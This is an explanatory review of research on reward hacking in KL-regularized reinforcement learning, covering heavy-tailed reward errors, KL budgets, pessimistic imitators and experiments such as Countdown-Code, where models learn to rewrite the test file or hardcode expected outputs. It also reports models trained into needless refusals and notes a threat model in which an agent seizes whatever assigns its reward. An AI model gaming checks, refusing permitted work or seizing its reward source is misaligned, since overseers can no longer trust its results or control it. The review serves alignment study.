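The theorem shows that policies with huge rewards and tiny divergences exist, but training may not reach them. In the table, the divergence falls as the threshold rises, but the high-scoring responses become harder to find. At a threshold of a million, the base model produces about one per trillion attempts.

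In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post presenting the same theorems, a reader argued that training would probably have to sample some of the extreme responses to learn them, and that developers could then easily spot them as reward outliers. The author changed the post to say that telling such a policy from the base model by watching its actions could be "difficult" rather than "impossible". The author was more worried about future training methods that might generalize to extreme responses without sampling them, or hide the process from people.

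A policy can also reach extreme rewards gradually, if each step toward them increases the reward. Kwa and colleagues showed this with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. During training, they adjusted β automatically to target a divergence of 0.5 nats.

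At first, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its responses were mostly that word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such a failure when it is easy to reach. According to the paper, the result depends on the training settings, and clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise had to create heavy tails artificially, because common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n would still select the same response, but it greatly increases the influence of extreme scores on a policy trained with a KL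 penalty.

With β at 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base model. The score from a stronger reward model, used to represent true utility, rose at first and then collapsed. Raising scores to a high power makes the largest ones much larger relative to β, which effectively weakens the penalty and may explain part of the collapse.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let a policy attack a reward model by sending it raw token numbers without the prompt. Such attacks can produce nonsense that scores extremely well. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed an inflated upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may give extreme scores to text found during training. Such scores alone don't satisfy the theorem's condition, which concerns the distribution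 of scores on the base model's own outputs.

Even with a heavy-tailed reward, Kwa and colleagues don't think training would necessarily end near zero divergence. Under a fixed penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, in which case utility might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. A policy that has used up its budget can still raise its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, but to stay within the budget it must hack less often or do its ordinary work less well. Once the hacks supply most of the reward, doing the ordinary work less well loses much less reward than hacking less often.

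### Bounded rewards and open-ended ones

The construction fails when the reward is bounded, because the reward can't keep growing as responses get rarer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.01 nats can then raise the average by at most about 0.07. Pass-or-fail rewards and scores clipped to a fixed range are both bounded.

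If responses have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so even an unclipped reward model has a highest possible score. The theorem is still a useful approximation if that score is enormous and the scores below it follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

Clipping limits how much a policy can gain from a single error, but it doesn't correct the error, and it can remove important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. If its reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from bankruptcy. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers commonly clip score changes to between −1 and 1 without harm.

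Unbounded rewards are most likely where the score measures a real-world outcome, such as profit or the number of people who use a product. The reward may also be unbounded when a coding agent is scored on how many times faster it makes a program. If the agent tampers with the timer so that the measured time is nearly zero, the apparent speedup can be arbitrarily large.

The theorem doesn't directly cover every such agent, because it assumes that the policy is the only source of randomness. A trading agent can make risky trades more likely, but it can't control when they pay off. The timer example comes closer to meeting this assumption, since the agent's own actions produce the extreme score.

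Utility may also be heavy-tailed in open-ended settings, where a few investments or inventions can be worth more than all the others combined. If utility has a much heavier tail than the error and the two are independent, filtering for very high scores finds real successes. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader expected the two tails to be about equally heavy. The author expected the error's tail to be heavier, partly because reward hacking often produces very high scores, but allowed that errors might be smaller if the reward model were as capable as the policy and developers kept updating it.

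Without an assumption about how error and utility vary together, the theory predicts almost nothing here, because a tiny divergence is compatible with any average error or utility. Work on formal guarantees hasn't filled this gap. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds how far learning falls short of the optimum when the reward model is somewhat wrong, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

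## Simple behaviours the base model cannot rule out

A strategy incurs a large KL penalty when the base model gives it low probability, so the penalty protects designers only if the base model gives low probability to the strategies they fear. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that it may not. The base model only imitates the people whom designers trust to avoid disasters. A careful imitator leaves some probability on actions those people would never take, especially simple behaviours in new situations. Training for reward can then multiply that probability, and the penalty measures only the policy's divergence from the imitator.

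Cohen and colleagues also assume that the proxy reward differs from the true utility, and that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward would be unacceptably risky. A capable agent acting in the real world might get such a reward by taking control of whatever assigns it. A useful penalty or budget must therefore at least keep the policy's reward well below the maximum.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

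Suppose trusted people never press a certain button, and the base model presses it 1% of the time. The divergence of the people from the base model, KL(people ‖ π0), is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the base model appears to imitate them very well. A policy that copies the base model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes presses the button and they never do. Cohen and colleagues use a two-outcome example of this kind to show that both divergences from the base model can be as small as we like while the policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

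Learning from demonstrations minimizes forward KL, which barely penalizes the imitator for giving small probability to things people never do. If the base model presses a button one time in a million and people never press it, a million demonstrations provide only about one nat of evidence against the model. A policy that always presses the button diverges from the base model by 13.8 nats. If we could measure its divergence from the people instead, it would be infinite, so no finite budget would allow the policy.

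### What a Bayesian imitator leaves open

Better imitation would not necessarily remove this probability. The theory concerns an ideal imitator, which starts with many hypotheses about how the people choose their actions, reweights them by Bayes' rule after each demonstration, and predicts with the weighted average. The hypotheses "teachers answer their students" and "teachers answer their students until the first lesson on the Moon, and then say nothing" fit every lesson so far equally well, so the data can't change their relative weights. When the lesson on the Moon begins, the second hypothesis still has the same weight relative to the other as it had in the prior.

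The prior comes from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and a program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Description length means Kolmogorov complexity, written K. If the clause about the Moon adds 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first. A clause describing an elaborate routine might add 1,000 bits, which would leave the hypothesis with almost no weight. Simple departures from past behavior therefore keep much more probability than complicated ones.

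The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies when some event happens for the first time in the agent's history, demonstrations included. There is then a policy that comes as close as we like to the highest achievable reward, as judged by the agent's own model of the world. Its total divergence from the imitator is less than

ln 2 · [ K(event) + K(reward) + K(target) + d ] nats.

The factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts bits to nats. The target is the threshold a search uses to identify a good enough policy, and d is a constant for the code that runs the search. The target's description length is hard to interpret, but adjusting the target slightly can make it simpler to describe.

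The proof pairs every program that might describe the people with a twin. The twin behaves identically until the event occurs, then searches for a policy that earns the target reward and follows it. If the bracketed terms add up to Δ bits, the twin is at most Δ bits longer, so it has at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. No observation before the event distinguishes the two, so the training data leaves this ratio unchanged. When the event occurs, the twins together hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all follow the same reward-seeking policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so the log ratio in the KL divergence can't exceed Δ · ln 2.

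The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. It matters only because, with more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular time step is an unprecedented event, and some very large numbers have short descriptions. Apart from a fixed overhead, "step 2³⁰", about a billion, takes about five bits to describe, since only the 30 needs specifying. "Step 2⁶⁰" takes about six. A history a billion times longer thus adds about one bit, or 0.69 nats. The agent can imitate the base model until such an event arrives, without using any of its KL budget.

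The bound also doesn't depend on how many steps the agent has left. As with an unusual opening to a response, most of the divergence comes at the switch, while the extra reward keeps accumulating. If switching adds 100 nats of divergence and β is 0.1, the total penalty is 10 points of reward. A strategy that earns an extra 0.01 points per step makes up for that in 1,000 steps.

The bound is loose for short conversations. A KL budget of 10 nats is about 14 bits, and a program that searches over policies is unlikely to be that short. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but even 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of code, would come to 693 nats. The theorem is more worrying for long-lived agents whose budget grows with every token. At 0.05 nats per token, the budget reaches 693 nats in about 14,000 tokens.

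### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether a real model shows anything similar, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without fine-tuning, which also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens, so the teacher could increase its total reward by drawing more positive replies or by fitting in more of them.

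They first tried the usual per-token KL penalty but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a network that can't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode and that learns how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. During training they gradually raised the budget to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

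With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges took so few tokens that many of them fit into an episode. The teacher used a large part of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the transcript made silence likely, since a language model tends to continue a run of empty lines. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies, and most of the divergence again came at the switch. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the teacher used almost all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

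GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared transcripts in pairs. The table shows how often the first of each pair won, with 95% margins of about two to five percentage points.

| Pair | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A 10-nat budget covers strategies with base rates down to about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps giving no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates. But they did not count such conversations. Mixtral learned from many kinds of documents, and blank worksheets or broken transcripts may be more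 common than silent teachers.

They also retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. This result supports their advice to watch the total divergence, since the per-token average fell while the behavior stayed the same or got worse.

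### From the ideal imitator to a trained network

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a trained network only approximates a Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues reply that the ideal represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary as real predictors become more careful. But an approximation can be very close to the ideal on average and still differ greatly from it in the rare situations that matter here.

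Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose total divergence from an ideal Bayesian mixture is at most η. The extra prediction error is at most proportional to η when averaged over environments by prior weight, but it can be on the order of η/w in a single environment with prior weight w. Li and Teng construct such cases from openings that have very low probability under the mixture. After an opening with probability one in a million, a predictor with η = 0.01 bits could guess at random for the next 10,000 symbols.

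The same arithmetic applies to the KL divergence from the base model that a strategy requires. Suppose the ideal imitator gives some reward-seeking behavior a probability of one in a million, so that adopting it requires a divergence of 13.8 nats. A network within about 0.01 nats of the ideal could give the behavior a probability of 1%, which lowers the required divergence to 4.6 nats. Another network equally close to the ideal could give it so little probability that the required divergence rises to about 10,000 nats. We therefore can't determine from the theorem or a low training loss whether a particular base model is safe to use.

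An agent that plans with a learned predictor also decides which situations the predictor will face. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extends the analysis to this case and notes that planning draws the agent toward situations where the predictor is too optimistic. The error can grow when the task is rare and when the agent's actions are rare in the training data, and in the worst case the two effects multiply. Suwandi adds that existing work comparing language models to universal predictors doesn't certify that any deployed model has a small η.

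The experiment does not test the premise that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Silence was simple and probably optimal for this reward, but as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it wasn't simple *because* it was optimal. In the theorem, the reward-seeking policy has a short description because "search for whatever earns the most" is a short program, however long it takes to run. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per token may be unable to run this search, and may then give the resulting actions much less probability than the theorem implies. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a policy can push a base model into a simple pattern with little divergence, and keep it there.

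The experiment is also small and old. Mixtral dates from around the start of 2024, the agent had only one trainable layer for choosing tokens on top of Mixtral's internal activations, and the experiment used only one reward. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the seven training runs because the agent had learned too little. They say that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the failure the theory describes. A newer model might give less probability to silent teachers, but a stronger optimizer would also find strategies that this one missed, so it isn't obvious which way the result would change.

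### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would change the base model rather than replace KL divergence. They show that a limit on total variation distance does worse, even when the base model perfectly imitates the people it learns from. Their candidate for a new base model is the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It ranks hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it. If the kept hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

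Suppose one hypothesis assigns probability 0.7 to a teacher answering, 0.3 to asking a question and 0 to staying silent, while another assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitator answers with probability 0.5, asks a question with probability 0.3 and never stays silent. It consults the teacher the remaining 20% of the time. A Bayesian average would give some probability to silence, which an optimizer could then amplify.

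If the kept hypotheses include the true description of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrator, so a budget on the first divergence also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator never takes, so any finite budget excludes such actions. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

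If the true description has prior weight w, it stays among the kept hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is 10⁻⁸, this probability is at least 99%. But a smaller α keeps more hypotheses, which produces more disagreement and more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the request probabilities, summed over all time, have a finite expected total, so the imitator asks less and less often. A request probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this, yet still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Their bound on the total is roughly 24 times the number of actions, divided by α³w. With two actions and the values above, the bound is about 5 × 10³¹, which is too large to help estimate how often a real system would ask.

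The simulation is more encouraging. In it, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it requested help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about 12,300 steps in each run needed a recommendation, so it requested help on roughly 4% of those.

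All of this requires that the true demonstrator be among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often infeasible, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong, and they offer no general advice on choosing α. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their remedy because it has no practical version for language models. They think an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophes are possible, they would want a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

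The KL constraint also limits what the policy can do. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another thought that reward generalizes further than behavior, since a person might sensibly reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if the steps along the way look like nothing that person would do. A third replied that where past rewards are a reliable guide, past behavior probably is too. A budget of 10 nats would still let a policy perform at the level of a person's best attempt in 22,000, but a larger budget doesn't help if no person would ever make the necessary move.

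### Later proposals

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a computable relative of the pessimistic imitator. The method combines several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without needing to know which. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that response, divided by the average over all the models. If three models give a response probabilities of 0.001, 0.000001 and 0.000001, and s is 2, the chance of acceptance is 0.3%. After R rejections, the method gives no answer.

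The probability of an unsafe output is then at most R times the average for the s safest models. Nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, and no model has to describe anyone exactly. But even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the procedure then often abstains. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training. Its method trains several policies on separate parts of a set of human preferences and combines them by a worst-case rule that favors responses on which the policies agree.

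*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent resemble a person. Its agent maximizes expected reward almost all the time. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose in an unfamiliar situation. When its predicted value falls to −1, it hands control to a trusted mentor. With L at 100 and rewards otherwise close to 1, a 2% chance of permanent loss is enough to trigger the handover. The agent is cautious because a Bayesian agent cannot rule out simple possibilities in new situations, which is the same limitation that undermines the KL budget.

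The agent provably does about as well as its best mentor eventually, at almost all times. Its reward-seeking part also provably never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. This second guarantee doesn't cover disasters that take a long program to describe, and the ideal agent is again uncomputable.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent that needs no universal prior and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. The paper proves that both the agent's average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking go to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are and transfer what it has learned between similar ones. Progress may be slow when states have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the bound on the average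 shortfall falls by only about half over a million steps.

Any practical version of Golden Handcuffs would have to use a learned predictor in place of the ideal one. Suwandi shows that if the error in the predicted values is small enough, a more cautious threshold ensures that the agent never skips a handover the ideal agent would have made. But Suwandi also gives a counterexample in which the approximate agent agrees with the ideal one about when to hand over, yet the guarantee about avoiding bad events doesn't hold for it.

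## Whether training inherits gaming or amplifies it

When gaming and honest work earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps them in the same ratio as the base model on each prompt. Training may not reach that policy, and many recipes leave out the penalty. In some experiments, gaming's share of the passing answers has held steady through training, and in others it has grown until it displaced honest work.

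### Leaky tests that changed little

The best evidence for inheritance is a preregistered comparison in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and its extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these problems, rewarding it for passing the original tests in one group of runs and the extra tests in the other. Both groups used the same problems, random seeds and amount of computation, with five runs of 400 steps each.

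Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) without a KL penalty. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, here eight, and makes each one more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average.

About 15% of the untrained model's programs that passed the original tests were false positives, meaning they failed the extra tests. During training on the original tests, the share went from 14.5% in the first quarter of the run to 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On held-out problems, the runs with stricter tests ended 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count any gap below 1.5 points as harmless.

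A pooled share can hide changes on individual problems, but the pattern across problems was also stable. The untrained model's share of false positives on a problem predicted the share during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems that this check had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

Zhang also looked for the same mistakes in three untrained models. In 9 of 11 persistent cases, the typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' false positives as of the trained models'. In the largest case, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong differed from one another, so training had not converged on a single exploit. These analyses were exploratory, unlike the main comparison.

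Training had opportunities to amplify the errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only false positives. A registered follow-up doubled the training to 800 steps on two other small models and again found no growth in errors, but for one of those models the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

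The result concerns a mild kind of gaming. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives from the main runs and confirmed that only 48% were wrong programs. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were defective. The wrong programs looked like real attempts with bugs, and a bug that passes the tests for one problem usually doesn't help with another.

### A trace of cheating in the demonstrations

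Training sharply increased gaming in two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code*, where one trick works on every problem. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it submits its answer by editing a Python file. It can also edit the file that tests the answer, so it can earn the reward by making the test accept anything. All eight were open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. The six that didn't learn to game the reward got better at the puzzle.

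The researchers then added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these demonstrations showed cheating, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

After this stage, the models still almost never gamed the reward, but several began to exploit it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached gaming rates of 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating demonstrations and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gaming stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

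The demonstrations change the base model that reinforcement learning starts from. A model that imitated them exactly would cheat in 1.2% of its responses, or about once in 83 samples. Always cheating would then require a divergence of 4.4 nats from that base model.

A higher base rate doesn't explain the whole rise. If the odds between equally rewarded answers had stayed fixed, a gaming share of 96% would mean cheating was 24 times as common as honest success before reinforcement learning. Since the cheating rate was then 1.2%, the honest success rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000, which seems far too low for a model that had just been trained on thousands of correct solutions.

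Honest performance also fell as gaming took over in these two models. That can't happen under the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the probability of every passing answer by exp(1/β)/Z. Z never exceeds exp(1/β), so this factor is at least 1, and it grows as β falls. Reweighting the base model can leave honest work much less common than gaming, but it can't make honest work rarer than it was before. This treats the two as equally rewarded, which is approximately true here, though the reward also included a small check on formatting. *Countdown-Code* doesn't state a KL coefficient, so it is unclear how strongly, if at all, training kept the models near their starting point.

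The demonstrations also influenced how the models gamed the task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the contaminated data, gamed almost exclusively by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to game through reinforcement learning alone, left the test intact and changed the target to a number it could reach.

More cheating in the demonstrations generally led to earlier and more frequent gaming. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 2,000, Qwen2.5-3B reached a gaming rate of about 19% when 5% of them showed cheating, and roughly 50% when 10% or 20% did. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at all three levels, but got there faster with more contamination. Llama-3.1-8B, however, barely gamed after the same 1.2% contamination that had a large effect on the Qwen models, so the fraction of bad demonstrations isn't enough to predict the outcome.

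Gaming spread to tasks outside the training set. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that gamed the visible tests rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. The model mostly did this by writing the expected outputs into its programs. Training on number puzzles can easily change behavior on HumanEval because the network uses the same parameters for both. The formula for the best policy gives no reason to expect such a change because it treats each prompt separately.

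### Rewards that prefer gaming

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* also reports amplification, but in a setting where gaming often earns more reward than honest work. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. The simplest reward checked only whether the model answered or refused, not what the answer said.

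A much larger model judged the responses, counting needless refusals and generic answers as hacking. With clear-cut training examples, the hacking rate was 42.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 18.3% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Adding ambiguous examples raised the smaller model's rate to 48.1%. With the clear-cut examples, a reward that also compared the response with a reference answer lowered the smaller model's rate to 25.5%.

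To separate new failures from inherited ones, the paper looks at the responses that scored higher than the starting model's response to the same question. In several settings, hacking was more common among these than among all responses, and the paper concludes that reinforcement learning was actively creating failures. This shows that the reward gains went disproportionately to bad responses. But the paper gives no hacking rate for the starting model, so the rates before and after training can't be compared. The judge's direct comparisons are better evidence of harm. Under the simplest reward, the judge scored the trained 32-billion-parameter model below its starting point on 54.9% of questions.

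These results don't contradict the invariance, because the rewards were unequal. On an ambiguous question, refusing earned 2 points and answering earned 0.5. Responses also lost 0.01 points per word, so a vague ten-word answer to a harmless question scored half a point more than a helpful sixty-word one. With β at 0.04, the formula for the best policy would multiply the odds of the vague answer relative to the helpful one by about 270,000, so theory predicts amplification here as well. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the real factor would differ.

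The paper's comparison of algorithms is more informative about training itself. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and penalized most other responses. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48% to 53% across three model sizes, while RLOO, a closely related algorithm, produced 67% to 68%. A third algorithm, DAPO, led to hacking as often as RLOO at 2 billion parameters, but its rate fell to 45.5% at 8 billion. The amount of gaming depends on how training searches for a policy as well as on the reward.

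### One set of parameters for every prompt

Li and colleagues offer an explanation of why gaming grows in some experiments and not in others. Ordinary gradient training doesn't preserve the odds between equally rewarded answers even on a single prompt. If two passing answers have probabilities π₁ and π₂ and the policy's overall pass rate is V, the logarithm of their odds changes at a rate proportional to

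(π₁ − π₂) · (1 − V).

The more common answer's lead grows until the policy passes every time. This calculation assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a real network, an update on one prompt also changes what the model does on others.

Suppose a wrong answer has the same probability, p, on every prompt, and the checker accepts it on a fraction u of them. On a prompt where the checker accepts it, the answer does better than the policy's average reward, V, so the update pushes it up in proportion to p · (1 − V). Where the checker rejects it, the answer does worse than average, and the update pushes it down in proportion to p · V. If the network's parameters carry every push equally to all prompts, the total is proportional to

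p · [ u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V ] = p · (u − V).

The wrong answer therefore becomes more common when u, the fraction of prompts on which the checker accepts it, is greater than the pass rate. If the policy passes half the time, an answer accepted on 80% of prompts becomes more common and one accepted on 10% becomes less common. The fraction needed rises with the pass rate, so a wrong answer can gain probability early in training and lose it later. An answer accepted on every prompt never loses probability this way. Correct answers usually differ from prompt to prompt, so reinforcing one does much less to raise the probability of the others.

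Li and colleagues tested this on a network small enough to calculate the probability of every response. It had about 100,000 parameters and answered each of 64 single-digit multiplication problems with one of 100 two-digit strings. On each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of checker errors fixed.

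Before reinforcement learning, wrong strings made up 0.128 of the accepted probability, averaged over problems. After training without a KL penalty, this gamed share was 0.025 when each problem had its own wrong string, and true accuracy was 97%. When all problems shared one wrong string, the gamed share averaged 0.160 over ten runs, with a standard error of 0.050, and true accuracy was 84%. The median of those runs ended at 0.11, slightly below the base model. In this version of the experiment, training clearly suppressed gaming when each problem had its own wrong string, but it did not clearly amplify gaming when the problems shared one.

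Amplification was unmistakable under other training settings. The table gives the change in the gamed share from the base model.

| Training method | Wrong string accepted on one problem | Wrong string accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, Adam optimizer | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| The same, with steps three times as large | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with eight samples per problem | −0.103 | +0.663 |
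| Exact gradients, plain gradient descent | −0.077 | +0.867 |

In the last row, the network that had one shared wrong string ended up giving that string on every problem, so its true accuracy was zero.

To check whether shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network and trained the copies separately. After that, the number of problems sharing a wrong string made almost no difference. When the same wrong string was accepted on every problem, the separate copies reduced gaming and reached 96% accuracy.

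A KL penalty restores the base model's proportions, even when that lowers accuracy. When each problem had its own wrong string, setting β to 0.3 brought the gamed share back to its original level and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%, because the penalty prevented training from removing these errors.

The starting model also matters, because the less often it gives a wrong answer on a prompt, the less an update suppresses that answer there. In one variant, the starting network gave the shared string about equally often on all problems, and training suppressed the string even when the checker accepted it on half of them. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should look for wrong answers that a model already gives on many prompts and that the checker accepts on most of those prompts. In one test, they compared two corrections to a checker, each of which removed 64 errors. Removing the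 one shared string left accuracy 8 percentage points higher than removing 64 separate strings, and 38 points higher with larger training steps.

The explanation fits the conflicting experiments fairly well. A bug that passes one MBPP problem's tests is specific to that problem, whereas rewriting the test file in *Countdown-Code* works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because nobody has measured the relevant quantities in those models. They also note that errors specific to one problem should decline under their theory, but Zhang found that such errors stayed level.

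The toy results also depend on step size. With the two largest step sizes under Adam, training amplified even the wrong strings that worked on only one problem. At every step size where training was stable, the gamed share was higher when more problems shared a string, but whether it ended above or below the base model's share varied. The formula p · (u − V) leaves out other influences between prompts that were about as large as the one it describes, and it applies only when a wrong answer is the same string across problems. Two programs that rewrite a test may share little text, so the strength of this effect in a large language model is still unknown.

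### Why improbability matters without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, a strategy's improbability no longer reduces its score, but it still affects whether training finds the strategy at all. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses it samples. If the base model follows a strategy once in a million responses, the probability that it appears at least once in 100,000 samples is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

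or about 10%. A strategy with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would be expected to appear ten times.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, averaging about 59,000 samples each. A strategy that the base model uses once per million samples would have about a 6% chance of appearing in a run of that size if training did not change its probability. They found that raising the number of samples per problem from 16 to as many as 64 could make gaming take over earlier, and suggest that larger groups of samples are more likely to include a rare hack.

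This barrier is lower for strategies that work on many prompts. Training needs to find such a strategy only once, on whichever prompt makes it most likely, and shared parameters can then spread it to the others. Rewarding intermediate steps also lowers the barrier, because each step makes the next one more probable, and contaminated demonstrations remove it almost entirely.

How strongly training reinforces a hack depends on the other responses in the group. GRPO usually measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If a hack is the only one of eight responses to pass, it scores 2.6 standard deviations above average. If six honest responses also pass and one fails, the hack and each of the six score only 0.38 above average. The hack therefore gets about seven times as much reinforcement when every other response fails as it does when six others pass.

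Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that training a model on its own samples also tends to keep it close to its starting point. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty or by supervised fine-tuning. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's other abilities. Of the four training methods they compared on the science questions, those using the model's own samples reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Whether a method also learned from wrong answers made little difference.

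The filtered model is the always-passing policy closest to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training on a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest always-passing policy that the network can represent. If the network can represent the filtered model, then under those conditions training without a KL penalty would converge to it, and gaming would make up exactly the same share of passing outputs as in the base model.

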